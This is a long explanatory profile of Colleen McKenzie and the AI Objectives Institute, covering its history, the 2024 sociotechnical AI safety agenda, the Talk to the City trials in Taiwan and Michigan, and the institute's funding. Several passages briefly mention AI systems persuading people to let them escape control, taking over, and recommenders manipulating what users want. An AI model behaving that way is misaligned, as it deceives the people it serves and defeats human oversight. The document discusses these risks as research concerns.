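# Colleen McKenzie, executive director of the AI Objectives Institute

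## McKenzie's career and the institute they joined

Colleen McKenzie is executive director of the AI Objectives Institute (AOI), according to the latest available list of officers from its US tax returns. AOI is a small American nonprofit research lab that studies how people can keep control of powerful AI systems and use them well, and builds software to help them do so. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist known for his work on online privacy, founded it with colleagues in 2021 and died the next year. McKenzie was also corresponding author on a 2024 AI safety research agenda written by fourteen researchers, three of them from AOI.

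On the donation page *Ai Objectives Institute*, AOI describes itself as a lab "decoding and realigning the incentives that determine AI futures". It starts with incentives, which is unusual for an AI lab, because Eckersley thought of a market as a kind of machine with a goal, much like an AI system, and thought that either could end up with the wrong goal.

### Alignment and the sociotechnical approach

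AI alignment is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers have to turn those goals into something they can train on, such as a score or a large set of human ratings, and the substitute never quite matches the original. A video site that trains its recommender to maximise viewing time will probably get more viewing time, perhaps by showing people whatever makes them angry. More capable systems make the problem worse because they find more unintended ways to raise the score. *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) follows an earlier survey by Ji and colleagues in dividing the work into "forward alignment", which means trying to get the goals right in training, and "backward alignment", which means checking the resulting system and governing its use.

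A sociotechnical approach studies an AI system together with the people, firms, markets and institutions around it. The term goes back to research on coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth described how new machinery at the coal face had broken up the small teams that British miners relied on. As a result, the mines got less out of the machines than their engineers expected, even though the machines themselves worked properly.

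The same distinction applies to software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, such as the COMPAS system used in American courts. A purely technical study would measure how often the predictions are right. A sociotechnical study would also examine questions that a more accurate model wouldn't settle, such as whose arrests produced the training data, what judges do with the score, and whether a defendant can challenge it.

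The approach also has a diplomatic advantage for McKenzie. Researchers who worry about AI have long fallen into two camps. One, usually called AI ethics, studies existing harms, such as bias, privacy violations and poor labour conditions. The other, usually called AI safety, grew out of concern that people might lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves. The two camps have often quarrelled over priorities. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, including McKenzie, wrote the *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* to find projects that both could support.

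It is debatable whether the approach really joins the two fields. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a version of the idea from Weidinger and colleagues, who in 2023 placed both fields inside safety engineering, the discipline that looks for hazards in a whole system and not only in its parts. The 2025 paper defines AI safety broadly enough to include bias, misinformation, privacy harms and economic harms, but still finds that treating it as a branch of safety engineering does not fit that definition neatly. Researchers can probably run joint projects without resolving this disagreement over how to define the field.

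### Eckersley's founding idea

*Peter Eckersley's homepage* describes him as a co-founder and chief scientist of AOI, a new nonprofit "to work on artificial intelligence and transformations of capitalism". The mention of capitalism is surprising given his CV. Eckersley had spent many years as chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. He then became the first director of research at the Partnership on AI, where companies and civil-society groups work on good practice, and was a visiting senior fellow at OpenAI. *A privacy hero's final wish* (Greenberg, 2023), a WIRED article, credits him with groundbreaking work to encrypt the web. His work on AI policy dealt mostly with high-stakes uses of machine learning in reoffending scores, self-driving vehicles, cybersecurity and weapons.

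Capitalism is relevant here because a market is arguably an optimiser, meaning a process that keeps adjusting itself to score better on some measure. Training an AI model is another such process. In a market, firms try things, the profitable ones grow, and the others shrink or copy them, so over time the market gets very good at producing whatever earns money. This works well when profit tracks what people need, but when it doesn't, the market becomes just as good at producing the wrong things. A factory that pays nothing for the smoke it puts out will make too much smoke, even though everyone working there may regret it. Bureaucracies can go wrong in a similar way when officials have to meet a target that only roughly measures the public good.

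AOI built this into its mission. According to Cause IQ's *Ai Objectives Institute*, a profile based on tax filings, the institute wants "the optimization power of large-scale systems such as AI, markets, and bureaucracies" to advance the interests of humanity. *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development*, a notice published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP on 6 March 2023, summarised the WIRED article. It gave the climate crisis, income inequality and "rampant nationalism" as examples of the single-minded, destructive forces that AOI wanted to steer AI away from. All three can arise without AI. On this view, people have long lived with misaligned optimisers, and AI is a new and much faster one.

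If the comparison holds, what people have learned about restraining firms and agencies may help with AI, and vice versa. It would also mean that aligning the model wouldn't be enough, because the company that trains it is under pressure from a market with its own objective. The second point seems stronger to me, or at least it needs fewer assumptions.

The first depends on how alike the two kinds of optimiser are, and one obvious difference is that nobody can retrain a market the way a developer can retrain a model. In a post introducing its research, the AI Objectives Institute wrote cautiously that solutions to problems in technical systems "may generalize to the dynamics of social systems, or vice versa".

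The organisation that was to test all this had two employees in 2021, according to Cause IQ. Eckersley was president and chief science officer, and Brittney Gallagher was secretary. The vice president, Anders Sandberg, a futurist then at Oxford, and the treasurer, Timothy Telleen-Lawton, were unpaid.

### Turan, Gallagher and the institute after 2022

Eckersley died suddenly in September 2022, when AOI was about a year old. IAPP reported that Deger Turan, an AI entrepreneur, signed on to lead it. Gallagher, Sandberg and Telleen-Lawton, who had set up the institute with Eckersley, stayed and were still on the board in 2024.

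The research post, written after Eckersley's death, gives the fullest account of how AOI saw its purpose at the time. Its guiding principle is differential technological development, which means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before the dangerous ones they protect against. AOI gave several reasons for choosing this strategy. It doesn't require anyone to predict exactly what a new technology will do. It remains useful at any stage, though acting early may achieve more. It also lets a small group make progress without directly fighting the industry's incentives, which matters because AOI could hardly win such a fight.

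AOI planned to model the problem as a repeated game. In each round a civilisation uses some of its capabilities, which either strengthens or weakens its ability to choose well in the next round. The post's main example is reliable information. If people can usually trust what AI systems tell them, they can keep telling true from false and will make better decisions about AI later. If they lose that trust or misplace it, good decisions become harder in every later round.

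AOI based a three-part programme on this. "Sociotechnical alignment" meant building AI in ways that make both the systems and the institutions using them easier to govern. "Scalable coordination" meant helping much larger groups deliberate and cooperate, and "human autonomy" meant protecting people's ability to make up their own minds. The post compares humanity to a team in an escape room, which has to solve the puzzles against the clock while its members stay calm and keep talking to each other.

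AOI also ruled out trying to make models more powerful. It had no plans for technical alignment or interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) except where these overlapped with social systems, though it called progress on both essential. AOI was therefore counting on other labs to work out how to steer AI systems, since good institutions won't be much help in supervising systems that no one knows how to steer.

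Turan took part in the research as well as running the organisation. Turan, Collins and colleagues contributed to *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency*, a plan for a proposed modular AI design called the Open Agency Architecture, in which people set a specification and check solutions against it. Evan Miyazono, who later co-wrote the 2024 agenda with McKenzie and Turan, was one of the plan's reviewers.

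### McKenzie's path

Public sources that are clearly about this Colleen McKenzie do not document McKenzie's education or earlier jobs, how they came to AI alignment, or when they joined AOI or became its director.

The first firm date is 2024, when the agenda appeared with McKenzie as corresponding author and AOI as their affiliation. Turan and Bruno Marnette were the other two authors from the institute. The names are in nearly alphabetical order, so McKenzie's place in the middle doesn't indicate how much they contributed. A corresponding author answers questions about a paper after publication and has often coordinated the project. Coordinating fourteen authors at about a dozen institutions would have been substantial work, but the label alone doesn't show who wrote what.

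AOI's Form 990 for the same year, the tax return in which American charities name the people who run them, is better evidence of McKenzie's position. The 2024 data on Siviq, a site that republishes these returns, list McKenzie as executive director and Gallagher as board chair, each working 40 hours a week. AOI named Gallagher as its principal officer and the keeper of its books. The executive director's duties included reviewing the return before it went to the board. So McKenzie held the top staff post alongside a full-time chair who had been there from the beginning. AOI reported seven employees for the year, up from two in 2021.

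The same return lists Turan as a board member working five hours a week. The other board members were Sandberg, Telleen-Lawton and former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley, who each worked one hour a week. An institute post from early 2025 calls Turan the president of AOI. He therefore kept a role and a senior title after McKenzie became executive director, but these sources don't show when the handover happened.

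Turan's later writing stayed close to Eckersley's idea. He co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper arguing that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that made those systems depend on them. McKenzie is not an author of the paper.

McKenzie's own statements are harder to find than the institute's. In one published transcript, McKenzie offers to "speak a little to AOI's intentions" and describes Talk to the City, AOI's tool for summarising what large groups of people think. They call it great for gathering input from large constituencies, but immediately add that AOI had not yet built in the "recursive loop" that would help a conversation develop over time and keep a record of it. McKenzie took the phrase from the team behind Recursive Public, an experiment in public consultation on AI, and some of that team were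 in the room. This is limited evidence, but it shows McKenzie representing AOI to others in the field and being frank about an unfinished product.

McKenzie was still listed as executive director in September 2025. Siviq's most recent return is for 2024, so AOI's leadership in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

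## The 2024 research agenda on sociotechnical AI safety

The agenda grew out of conversations in 2023 between AI safety and AI ethics researchers who wanted to work together more. Most took place at that year's workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and others at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Curtis and colleagues collected the proposals that participants thought relevant to both fields, then dropped those that called for no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing corporate structures. They also dropped proposals that had very little support or that nobody was available to discuss in depth, so a topic's absence doesn't necessarily mean that it lacked support.

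McKenzie, the corresponding author, was still the contact when Curtis and colleagues posted the paper on SSRN, a repository for research papers, in March 2025. McKenzie's willingness to answer for the paper in public suggests broad agreement with it, but McKenzie may not share every opinion in it. Some passages seem to come from particular co-authors. For example, one proposal explains how "we" want to extend a survey project at the University of Southern California, and Ravi Iyer is the only author from that university.

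### Where ethics and safety overlap

Curtis and colleagues argue that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety want many of the same results, and that safety research could use what ethics researchers know about technology's effects on people. For example, a very persuasive chatbot could spread misinformation or talk people into letting it escape their control. The first danger is familiar in AI ethics and the second in AI safety. Researchers in both fields need a test of how persuasive a model is, so it makes sense for them to build it together.

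Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argued that only a sociotechnical approach could really limit the dangers of advanced AI. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who commented on a draft of the agenda, also co-organised a Stanford workshop on the subject. According to Stanford HAI (2024), he told participants that setting a goal like "safety" requires an understanding of incentives and power as well as deep technical work.

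David Krueger, who co-wrote the agenda, argued in a 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, that safety is expensive and everyone shares the benefit, so nobody has enough reason to pay for it. McKenzie co-wrote only the agenda, which makes a more modest version of this argument.

### The fifteen proposals

Seven of the proposals concern governance. Four call for research on combining people's preferences, legal liability for harm from AI, which deliberation processes work best, and democratic decisions that cross national borders. The other three are to require developers to hear from affected groups before releasing a powerful system, to give whistleblowers better support, and to design AI systems that people can inspect piece by piece.

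Another five are about understanding AI systems. Curtis and colleagues want to judge interpretability research by whether it helps people predict and correct a model's behaviour. They also propose studying accidents, teaching the public with interactive tools, and testing models for bias and dangerous abilities.

The fifth concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and so pass on somebody's idea of a good answer. Outsiders can at least probe a closed chatbot for weaknesses, but they can't probe a private reward model, even though a company may reuse it to train later systems.

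The last three deal with effects on society. One would survey people about harmful experiences online, because companies tend to count only content that breaks their rules, and posts that stir up fear of a group often don't break them. Another would build AI tools that help run discussions between polarised groups. The third is about manipulation. A recommender can raise its score by giving users what they want, but it may also learn to change what they want into something easier to supply.

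### Combining preferences

A company that trains one model for much of the world has to turn the views of very different people into something a programmer can implement. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, shows why this is hard. Suppose three users are deciding how a chatbot should handle medical questions. (The example is invented.)

| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
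|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer fully | Answer with a warning | Refuse |
| 2 | Answer with a warning | Refuse | Answer fully |
| 3 | Refuse | Answer fully | Answer with a warning |

Two of the three prefer a full answer to a warning, two prefer a warning to a refusal, and two prefer a refusal to a full answer. Every option loses to another, so the result depends on the voting method or the order of the votes.

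Curtis and colleagues accept that a formula can't settle who should have a say, how to measure what people want, or how to combine the answers. They want formal methods to work inside larger institutions where people can negotiate. They also point out a problem with preferences about other people's behaviour. If many users want to restrict how their neighbours live, a model that simply adds up preferences may take away the neighbours' freedom. Leaving such preferences out could make a model perform worse in the short term, but they seem willing to accept that.

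### Deliberation without power

Deliberation may help because people sometimes change their minds when they hear each other's reasons. To make it useful in AI governance, Curtis and colleagues propose that researchers work out what a good deliberation process should achieve, run experiments to see which processes achieve it, and publish the results in a form practitioners can use. They also propose giving these processes real control over decisions. Without it, they warn, the result may be "democracy washing", in which a company consults the public for show and then does what it likes.

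The first three steps are research, but the fourth requires someone with power to give some of it up, and no experiment can make a company do that. AOI encountered this problem in a consultation pilot it ran with the think tank Chatham House and the Taiwanese civic project vTaiwan. The three organizations formed one of ten teams that OpenAI funded to test public input into AI. A pilot like this can improve the method, but paying for a consultation doesn't oblige a company to follow its results.

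Technical work has moved faster. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts many group statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, simulates an election and returns the winner. The system could in principle mediate between very large numbers of people, but large deliberations face an old trade-off between broad participation, serious discussion and an equal voice for everyone. It is unclear how far a mediator can ease that trade-off.

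Political parties may reach the fourth step more easily because, unlike consultants, they can vote on the outcome. *Supercooperation* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) describes a Japanese party, Team Mirai, that turns citizens' conversations with AI into law.

### Whistleblowers and accidents

Curtis and colleagues think whistleblowers in AI face particular difficulties. Much of the work happens in private companies under non-disclosure agreements, and the details are highly technical. The law has also fallen behind, so an employee may discover something dangerous that isn't illegal.

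They suggest protecting people who reveal harms that experts already consider serious, such as biased algorithms or deceptive and highly capable AI, even before legislators ban them. Without any new law, a fund could pay legal costs, and advisers could help people protect their identity or put them in touch with regulators and journalists. The research would examine what holds potential whistleblowers back and which support would help most.

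The accident proposal draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who in 2004 published a method for finding faults in the relations between parts, including people and institutions, as well as in the parts themselves. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a standard example of an accident in which each part worked as designed. The lander's legs probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which engineers knew could happen. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air, causing it to crash.

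Curtis and colleagues argue that recommender systems can fail in the same way. Users click on what interests them, the algorithm shows them more of it, and the harm comes from this loop. An investigator who examined only the software might find nothing wrong. The researchers therefore want developers to set up monitoring before accidents happen, since such a loop is hard to reconstruct later without good records. They also propose adding templates for this kind of analysis to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

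California has since legislated on both subjects. SB 53, its law on advanced AI, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the law as an obligation for all five AI labs it compares.

The whistleblower rules are narrower than the agenda's proposal. They focus on catastrophic risks and breaches of the law itself, so they would probably not protect someone who revealed ordinary algorithmic bias. The incident rule requires a report within 15 days so that the state learns quickly that something went wrong, whereas the kind of study Leveson recommends could take months. There is no evidence that the agenda influenced the law.

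### The modular architecture and AOI's prototype

The most ambitious proposal is for a different kind of AI system, which assumes that none of its AI components is trustworthy. It has three steps:

1. An AI tool helps people write a specification, an explicit and checkable statement of what a solution must satisfy. They can review and change it before anything else happens.
2. A second tool proposes solutions.
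3. A third tool produces a proof that a proposed solution meets the specification.

David "davidad" Dalrymple and Eric Drexler's Open Agency Architecture follows this pattern but also accepts evidence short of proof. *Open Agency Architecture*, by Chipmonk, Leventov and niplav, connects it to the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Drexler (2023) argues in *The Open Agency Model* that large projects need separate planning, decision-making and auditing, and that merging them into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks. Human organisations have long separated these roles for much the same reason.

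Suppose a manufacturer wants to buy parts, and the specification caps the cost at $1m and each supplier's share of the order at 40%.

| Plan | Cost | Largest supplier's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.9m | 60% | Fails |
| B | $0.98m | 35% | Passes |

Plan A is cheaper, but it fails the check because of the 60% share. Plan B costs the company $80,000 more and makes it less dependent on one supplier. The 40% limit also means the company needs at least three suppliers, since with two, one would always provide at least half.

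The main advantage is that people can see the 40% limit and argue about it. A manager could say that 60% is safe enough, and if the others agreed, they could change the number and accept Plan A. In an ordinary model, a similar judgment might be somewhere in the training data, where nobody could find it or vote on it. People can also combine specifications, so that a plan must satisfy national and local rules as well as the company's.

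However, the check can't catch a harm that the specification omits. Plan B would pass even though all of its suppliers might buy a vital component from the same factory, in which case one fire would stop the whole order. The proof also depends on a model of the world. If that model underestimates shipping costs, the plan may pass the check but actually cost $1.2m.

In an earlier post, the AI Objectives Institute said it wanted to show that a modular system could match or beat a single large model in limited learning environments. It also hoped to produce an open-source blueprint for institutions that could keep improving their own procedures. By the time of the agenda, the institute was building a small prototype for supply chain economics. Atlas Computing, the organisation of co-author Evan Miyazono, was working on cybersecurity and biochemistry, and Digital Gaia was working on environmental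 policy. The agenda reports no results from any of these prototypes.

Supply chains are a sensible place to start because costs and shares are easy to measure. Fairness would be much harder to specify, and Curtis and colleagues say such goals are difficult to formalise in a way that works everywhere.

### Breadth and gaps

The agenda covers liability law, reward models and teenagers' experiences online, so it can't go very deep into any of them. Curtis and colleagues don't rank the proposals or estimate their costs, so a funder who could afford only two would need other advice on which to choose. The agenda is more useful as a list of possible collaborations than as a plan.

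In a frank section on limitations, they say that their backgrounds lean towards safety and harms from existing machine learning, and that the list reflects their interests. It leaves out research on the beliefs that drive AI development and on how complicated individual preferences can be. They add that later work would benefit from experts in social justice, legal theory and international governance. The lack of this expertise is a serious gap, because the agenda includes proposals on liability and on governance across borders. It also weakens the attempt to bring the two fields together, since they mostly start from safety research and add social context.

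Shallow Review lists the agenda in *Aligned to who?*, its page on work that takes the diversity of human values seriously, and estimates that 5 to 15 people work full time in the area. That would be at most one person for each of the agenda's proposals. But the category is too narrow for the agenda, which also covers interpretability and testing, and many other researchers work on those under different headings.

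### AOI's essay on the word "alignment"

In February 2024 AOI published *The problem with the word alignment*, a more theoretical argument about the field. Peli Grietzer, then AOI's research fellow, wrote it, drawing on internal writings by Tushita Jha, then its research director. It sets out their view and AOI's, and McKenzie is not credited on it.

Grietzer argues that people use "the alignment problem" for at least six different problems:

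- **P1:** preventing AI agents from taking over
- **P2:** making AI's reasoning intelligible to people
- **P3:** making AI good at the tasks people give it
- **P4:** making sure that AI strengthens human agency and doesn't erode it
- **P5:** teaching advanced AI agents a human utility function, a mathematical account of how much people value different outcomes
- **P6:** making sure that AI leads to good results for society in the long run

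An AI could solve one of these problems without solving another. If it kept everyone safe and happy but made all their decisions, it would solve P1 but not P4. When one researcher announces progress on alignment and means P3, another may think they mean P1 and suspect a company of presenting a better product as safety work. Grietzer thinks both researchers should say how they believe the two problems are related.

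The essay mainly criticizes what Grietzer calls the Berkeley Model, which reduces all six problems to P5. He rejects three of the model's assumptions and traces it to CHAI, the group at whose workshop most of the conversations behind the agenda took place.

One is that engineers can work out how to give an AI values without knowing which values people will choose. Grietzer replies that some values may be easier to teach with one training method than another, so the choice of method may limit the choice of values.

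He also denies that teaching AI human values is the central difficulty. People can be good friends without fully knowing what their friends care about, and an AI could understand human values without caring about them. A real product's behaviour depends on its instructions, interface and users as well as its model.

The remaining assumption is that alignment doesn't depend on its social setting. On this point, Grietzer builds on Eckersley's worry about markets, adding pressures from bureaucracy, politics and reputation.

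One reader suspected that the friendship example misunderstood the Berkeley Model. A defender of the model could also point out that friends share a human nature, and that an AI may have to learn much of what they take for granted. Another reader thought a broad label was useful, as "ethics" is for a field with many branches. Someone replied that a name for the whole family of problems would help, but that the trouble starts when people talk past each other, citing a machine learning workshop where "alignment" mostly meant P3.

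Grietzer admits that AOI's view tacitly assumes an AI system is "at least minimally controllable", since a company could not otherwise pass its profit motive on to it. He therefore wants technical safety engineering alongside better institutions, and warns that focusing only on present harms could lead people to overlook technical dangers.

### McKenzie in their own right

McKenzie made their clearest public argument in a talk on deliberation, given before the agenda. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) lists the talk among the presentations at a meeting of about sixty researchers, engineers and funders at the Internet Archive in San Francisco on 10 and 11 July 2023. Miyazono also spoke there, on open agency systems. The programme lists McKenzie's affiliation as AOI, so they were at the institute by that summer. According to a short biography on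 the talk's page, they had earlier spent eight years as a product manager at startups and large companies, and had experience developing software, designing interfaces and managing operations.

According to the Foresight Institute, which organised the meeting, McKenzie argued in *Scaling Deliberation* that asking people which outcome they prefer isn't enough, because opinions change and votes can run into the dilemmas of social choice. Discussion lets people explain their reasons and discover the values behind them.

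For example, suppose the third chatbot user, who ranked warnings last, learns in discussion that they prevent many mistakes and moves them up to second place. Answering with a warning now beats both alternatives by two votes to one, and the cycle disappears. Discussion won't always resolve a cycle, but it can reveal why the third user disliked warnings, which a vote alone would not.

McKenzie next turned to the problem of scale, since a million people can't hold a discussion the way a small group can. They thought technology could help, and presented AOI's Talk to the City as a start. They wanted later versions to find compatible views, track how preferences change, and help large groups organise themselves. Much of this reappears in the agenda's proposals on deliberation, which are probably the parts of the paper closest to McKenzie's own interests.

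In a later conversation, McKenzie, who has a background in product management, said the best way to improve such tools was to build them for a particular group of people or set of topics. McKenzie also described the Taiwanese government's interest in AOI's results as "really exciting".

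## The institute's projects and funding

Talk to the City, the opinion-summarising tool McKenzie presented in San Francisco, is the AOI project with the most public evidence behind it. In *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (2024), a paper for a series on AI and democracy at IE University in Spain, Turan and McKenzie explain how the tool works and what happened when three groups tried it.

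The tool is meant to ease the problem of scale that McKenzie raised in that talk. An opinion poll can reach thousands of people, but only with narrow questions, because somebody has to read all the answers. If a language model read them instead, a city could in principle let everyone answer in their own words.

### From opinions to a report

Suppose a union asks its members what would most improve their workplace. (The example is invented.) Some members type an answer and others record one, which software transcribes. The tool then takes four steps:

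1. A language model reads everything and draws up a list of topics and subtopics, such as "Safety" with "Air quality" under it.
2. The model goes through each person's answer, pulls out the main claims and files each one under a subtopic, together with the words it came from. "I get headaches by the presses every afternoon" might become "The press room needs better ventilation".
3. The model compares the claims within each subtopic and merges any that make the same point, keeping everyone's original words.
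4. The software sorts the topics by number of claims and produces an interactive report with charts.

Readers can open the ventilation claim and find the member's remark about headaches. The member never asked for ventilation. That was the model's guess based on the remark, and without the link it would look like a demand from the union's members.

Turan and McKenzie used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo for this work. Both models are long out of date, so newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes described below.

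An older AOI page, *Talk to the City*, describes a version of the tool that clustered similar arguments on a map of opinions, and lists Bruno Marnette as team lead. McKenzie's documented work on the project is presenting the tool and writing about it with Turan.

### Workshops in Taiwan

The biggest body of text came from Taiwan, where the Taiwan AI Academy led five workshops on AI in 2023. More than 400 people took part and gave over 2,000 opinions. The organisers first interviewed experts to decide what to ask, then sent participants background reading. One workshop used small groups, and another used a "fishbowl", in which audience members could join a small panel whenever they wanted to speak. The organisers summarised the transcripts both by hand and with Talk to the City and Polis, an older tool on which people vote on each other's statements.

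Each workshop had its own subject, such as medical data or education. The Talk to the City report covered all five subjects and also included themes that ran through several workshops, such as AI's effects on society and culture. Turan and McKenzie expect that a human analyst would have organised the report by workshop and might have missed these themes. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by having an analyst write a report.

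AOI and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs then interviewed several people who had used other online deliberation tools. They agreed that the new reports explained the context of a debate better. This result is encouraging, but the group was small and the interviewers had a stake in the tool. Turan and McKenzie don't report any policy changes resulting from the workshops.

The time saved may be easier to establish. In a transcript on SayIt, an archive of Taiwanese meetings, a speaker says that Talk to the City now automatically finds clusters of opinion and points of division, which used to take senior researchers about a month.

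An early version of the Taiwanese report also contained a mistake. One person had asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer hospital visits for patients, and another whether technology would reduce the number of people who accompany patients to hospital. The report merged these questions into a claim that technology may reduce how often caregivers visit the hospital, which neither person had said.

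Turan and McKenzie think such errors come from a trade-off between brevity and clarity. A short report has to group different ideas under the same heading, and a long one is hard to skim. They chose a long report for Taiwan because its readers didn't need a quick summary.

### A test of accuracy in Michigan

The best check on the tool's accuracy comes from a much smaller project. In the summer of 2023, AOI and Silent Cry, a nonprofit that supports formerly incarcerated people and their families, collected about eight hours of video interviews with 12 people in Michigan, ten of whom had been in prison. The interviewers asked them what problems their community faced and what might solve them. Their answers had a lot in common, including trouble finding work and housing, and difficulty with digital technology after long sentences.

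The participants then reviewed every claim that the model had drawn from their own interviews.

| Result of the review | Claims |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate summary | 7 |
| Filed under the wrong topic | 4 |
| Removed, as a duplicate or for another reason | 15 |
| No objection | 503 |
| Total | 529 |

Participants objected to 26 claims, or 4.9%. This probably overstates how often the model misrepresented someone, because some claims were removed only as duplicates. Counting only inaccurate summaries, the rate is 1.3%. Turan and McKenzie report that the review found no invented claims. The objections were unevenly spread. Six people had none, while one asked AOI to remove five of their 37 claims.

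Twelve people is a small sample, but they were the right people to ask because they knew best what they had meant. AOI corrected the 11 inaccurate or misfiled claims, and the participants approved the new versions.

### How minority views can get lost

The participants checked the claims that the model had extracted, so the 4.9% error rate doesn't measure whether the report left out anything important.

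One woman in the Michigan project, for example, couldn't find housing after leaving prison, even though she had done everything right. She moved into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the street, and repaired it over several years until the owner signed it over to her. Every version of the report left her story out of the quotations supporting better access to housing, so a reader would learn that people wanted better housing but not what she had gone through without it.

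The model may also merge an unusual opinion with a more common one that sounds similar, as it did with the hospital visits. Sorting topics by number of claims puts the rarest concerns at the bottom. Turan and McKenzie add that companies' safety training, which teaches models to avoid giving offence, may lead a model to soften opinions that many people find offensive. They think a consultation has to report even those opinions accurately.

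AOI's main safeguard against errors in the model's report is the link from each claim to its source. Turan and McKenzie also suggest asking participants to confirm the summaries of their views, and comparing the model's report with a quick report by people who were there. They advise users to look more for ideas the model has merged than for ideas it has invented.

These safeguards work much better against distortion than omission. A reader can open a claim to check whether it is fair, but this doesn't reveal opinions the model left out. Comparing the report with a human summary would help, though people can overlook minority opinions too. A more direct test would be to add some rare opinions to a set of transcripts and count how many reach the final report. Individual confirmation also gets harder as a consultation grows, especially if the organisers have made the contributions anonymous,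 as they did in Taiwan.

The tool can't represent people who stay silent, either. AOI's third trial was with the Mina Foundation, which governs a blockchain project. Fewer than half of Mina's members responded, and many of those voted without giving a reason, so the report was thin. Turan and McKenzie hope that a chatbot that asks follow-up questions will draw out fuller answers, though it could only do so from people willing to talk to it.

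### AOI's other projects

The AI Supply Chain Observatory aims to help people respond to supply chain disruptions by spotting early signs of trouble and tracing them to a root cause. AOI's prototype of the Open Agency Architecture also deals with supply chains. In February 2025, AOI held a hackathon on extreme weather for the Observatory.

Weather suits the project because one storm can cause shortages that seem unrelated. Suppose a flood closes a factory that makes a cheap valve. A month later, one company runs short of medical ventilators and another of brewing equipment, and each might blame its own supplier. A good warning system would detect the late valve deliveries first and connect both shortages to the flood.

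Moral Mirror is a prototype AI journal for people who want to understand themselves better. Lucid Lens is a tool to help people see where online content comes from and what its makers intend. AOI has also planned a study comparing how markets and AI systems optimise, which goes back to Eckersley's founding idea.

The AI Objectives Institute's Talk to the City and Observatory projects were both active in 2025. In September 2025, the code page for Talk to the City linked to a live version that anyone could try. The last dated evidence for Moral Mirror is a 2023 grant. It is unconfirmed whether the institute was still working on any of these projects in 2026.

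This mixture made AOI hard to classify, as Gavin found in the 2023 survey *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, which listed it as having seven researchers and resources in the low millions of dollars. The survey sorted technical research into categories such as understanding models and controlling them, and it left out governance. AOI fit awkwardly because it had decided against most technical alignment work.

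### Grants

The estimate of AOI's resources looks about right. By the end of 2023, AOI had three known grants worth $1.477m, and a fourth followed in 2024.

| Date | Amount | Funder | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | $485,000 | Jaan Tallinn | Foresight Institute |
| First half of 2023 | $492,000 | Probably Jaan Tallinn | The Goodly Institute |
| October 2023 | $500,000 | Future of Life Institute | Not published |
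| 2024 | $538,000 | Jaan Tallinn | AOI |

The grants total $2.015m, all for the institute, not for McKenzie personally. Foresight and Goodly acted as receiving charities, accepting grants on behalf of AOI, which had no charitable status of its own.

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), a small group of "recommenders" estimate how valuable extra money would be to each applicant, then discuss their estimates and revise them. The donors decide how much weight to give each recommender. The system favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that all of them moderately like, so a grant to AOI doesn't mean that the whole group was enthusiastic.

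The fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) shows that AOI's $492,000 included a $140,000 advance. Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, both funded that round, and the announcement doesn't list their contributions separately. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Objectives Institute* (2026) attributes the grant to Tallinn, but the wiki is an aggregator, which makes it a weaker source than the fund.

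The Future of Life Institute also gave AOI $500,000 directly, for Talk to the City and Moral Mirror. It published the grant on 19 October 2023, and its *2023 Grants* lists the status as "Funds allocated".

In 2024 the fund divided its recommenders into three tracks: Main, Fairness and Freedom. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that AOI received $419,000 from the Fairness Track, more than any other applicant and nearly a fifth of that track's money. The other two tracks gave it nothing, and the remaining $119,000 came from a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's preferences. AOI's strongest supporters that year were therefore people chosen to consider fairness, which is usually a concern of AI ethics, although the donor is better known for funding AI safety. This fits AOI's attempt to work across both fields.

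Turan was a recommender on the Main Track in the same round. That track gave AOI nothing, so he didn't direct money to the institute through it, but his preferences counted towards the simulated average. It is unclear whether he recused himself from AOI's application.

The fund's figures are recommendations, and it warns that some grants may fall through. The 2024 grant seems to have arrived, because Impala, a site that profiles charities, lists AOI's largest grant that year as just over $538,000. The 2021 grant is harder to confirm. Cause IQ reports total contributions of $436,500 that year, which is less than the recommended grant alone, and lists only $35,063 from Foresight. Foresight may have passed on the rest later or spent it on AOI's behalf.

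Impala lists Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy and Foresight as funders of the institute in 2024. The list does not include Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) or the Long-Term Future Fund, two prominent funders of AI safety.

### Charitable status and accounts

According to its donation page, AOI received 501(c)(3) nonprofit status in 2024, which lets American donors deduct their gifts. Holdings, a directory of nonprofits, dates the tax authority's ruling to September. This fits the grants, since the fund first listed AOI as its own receiving charity that year.

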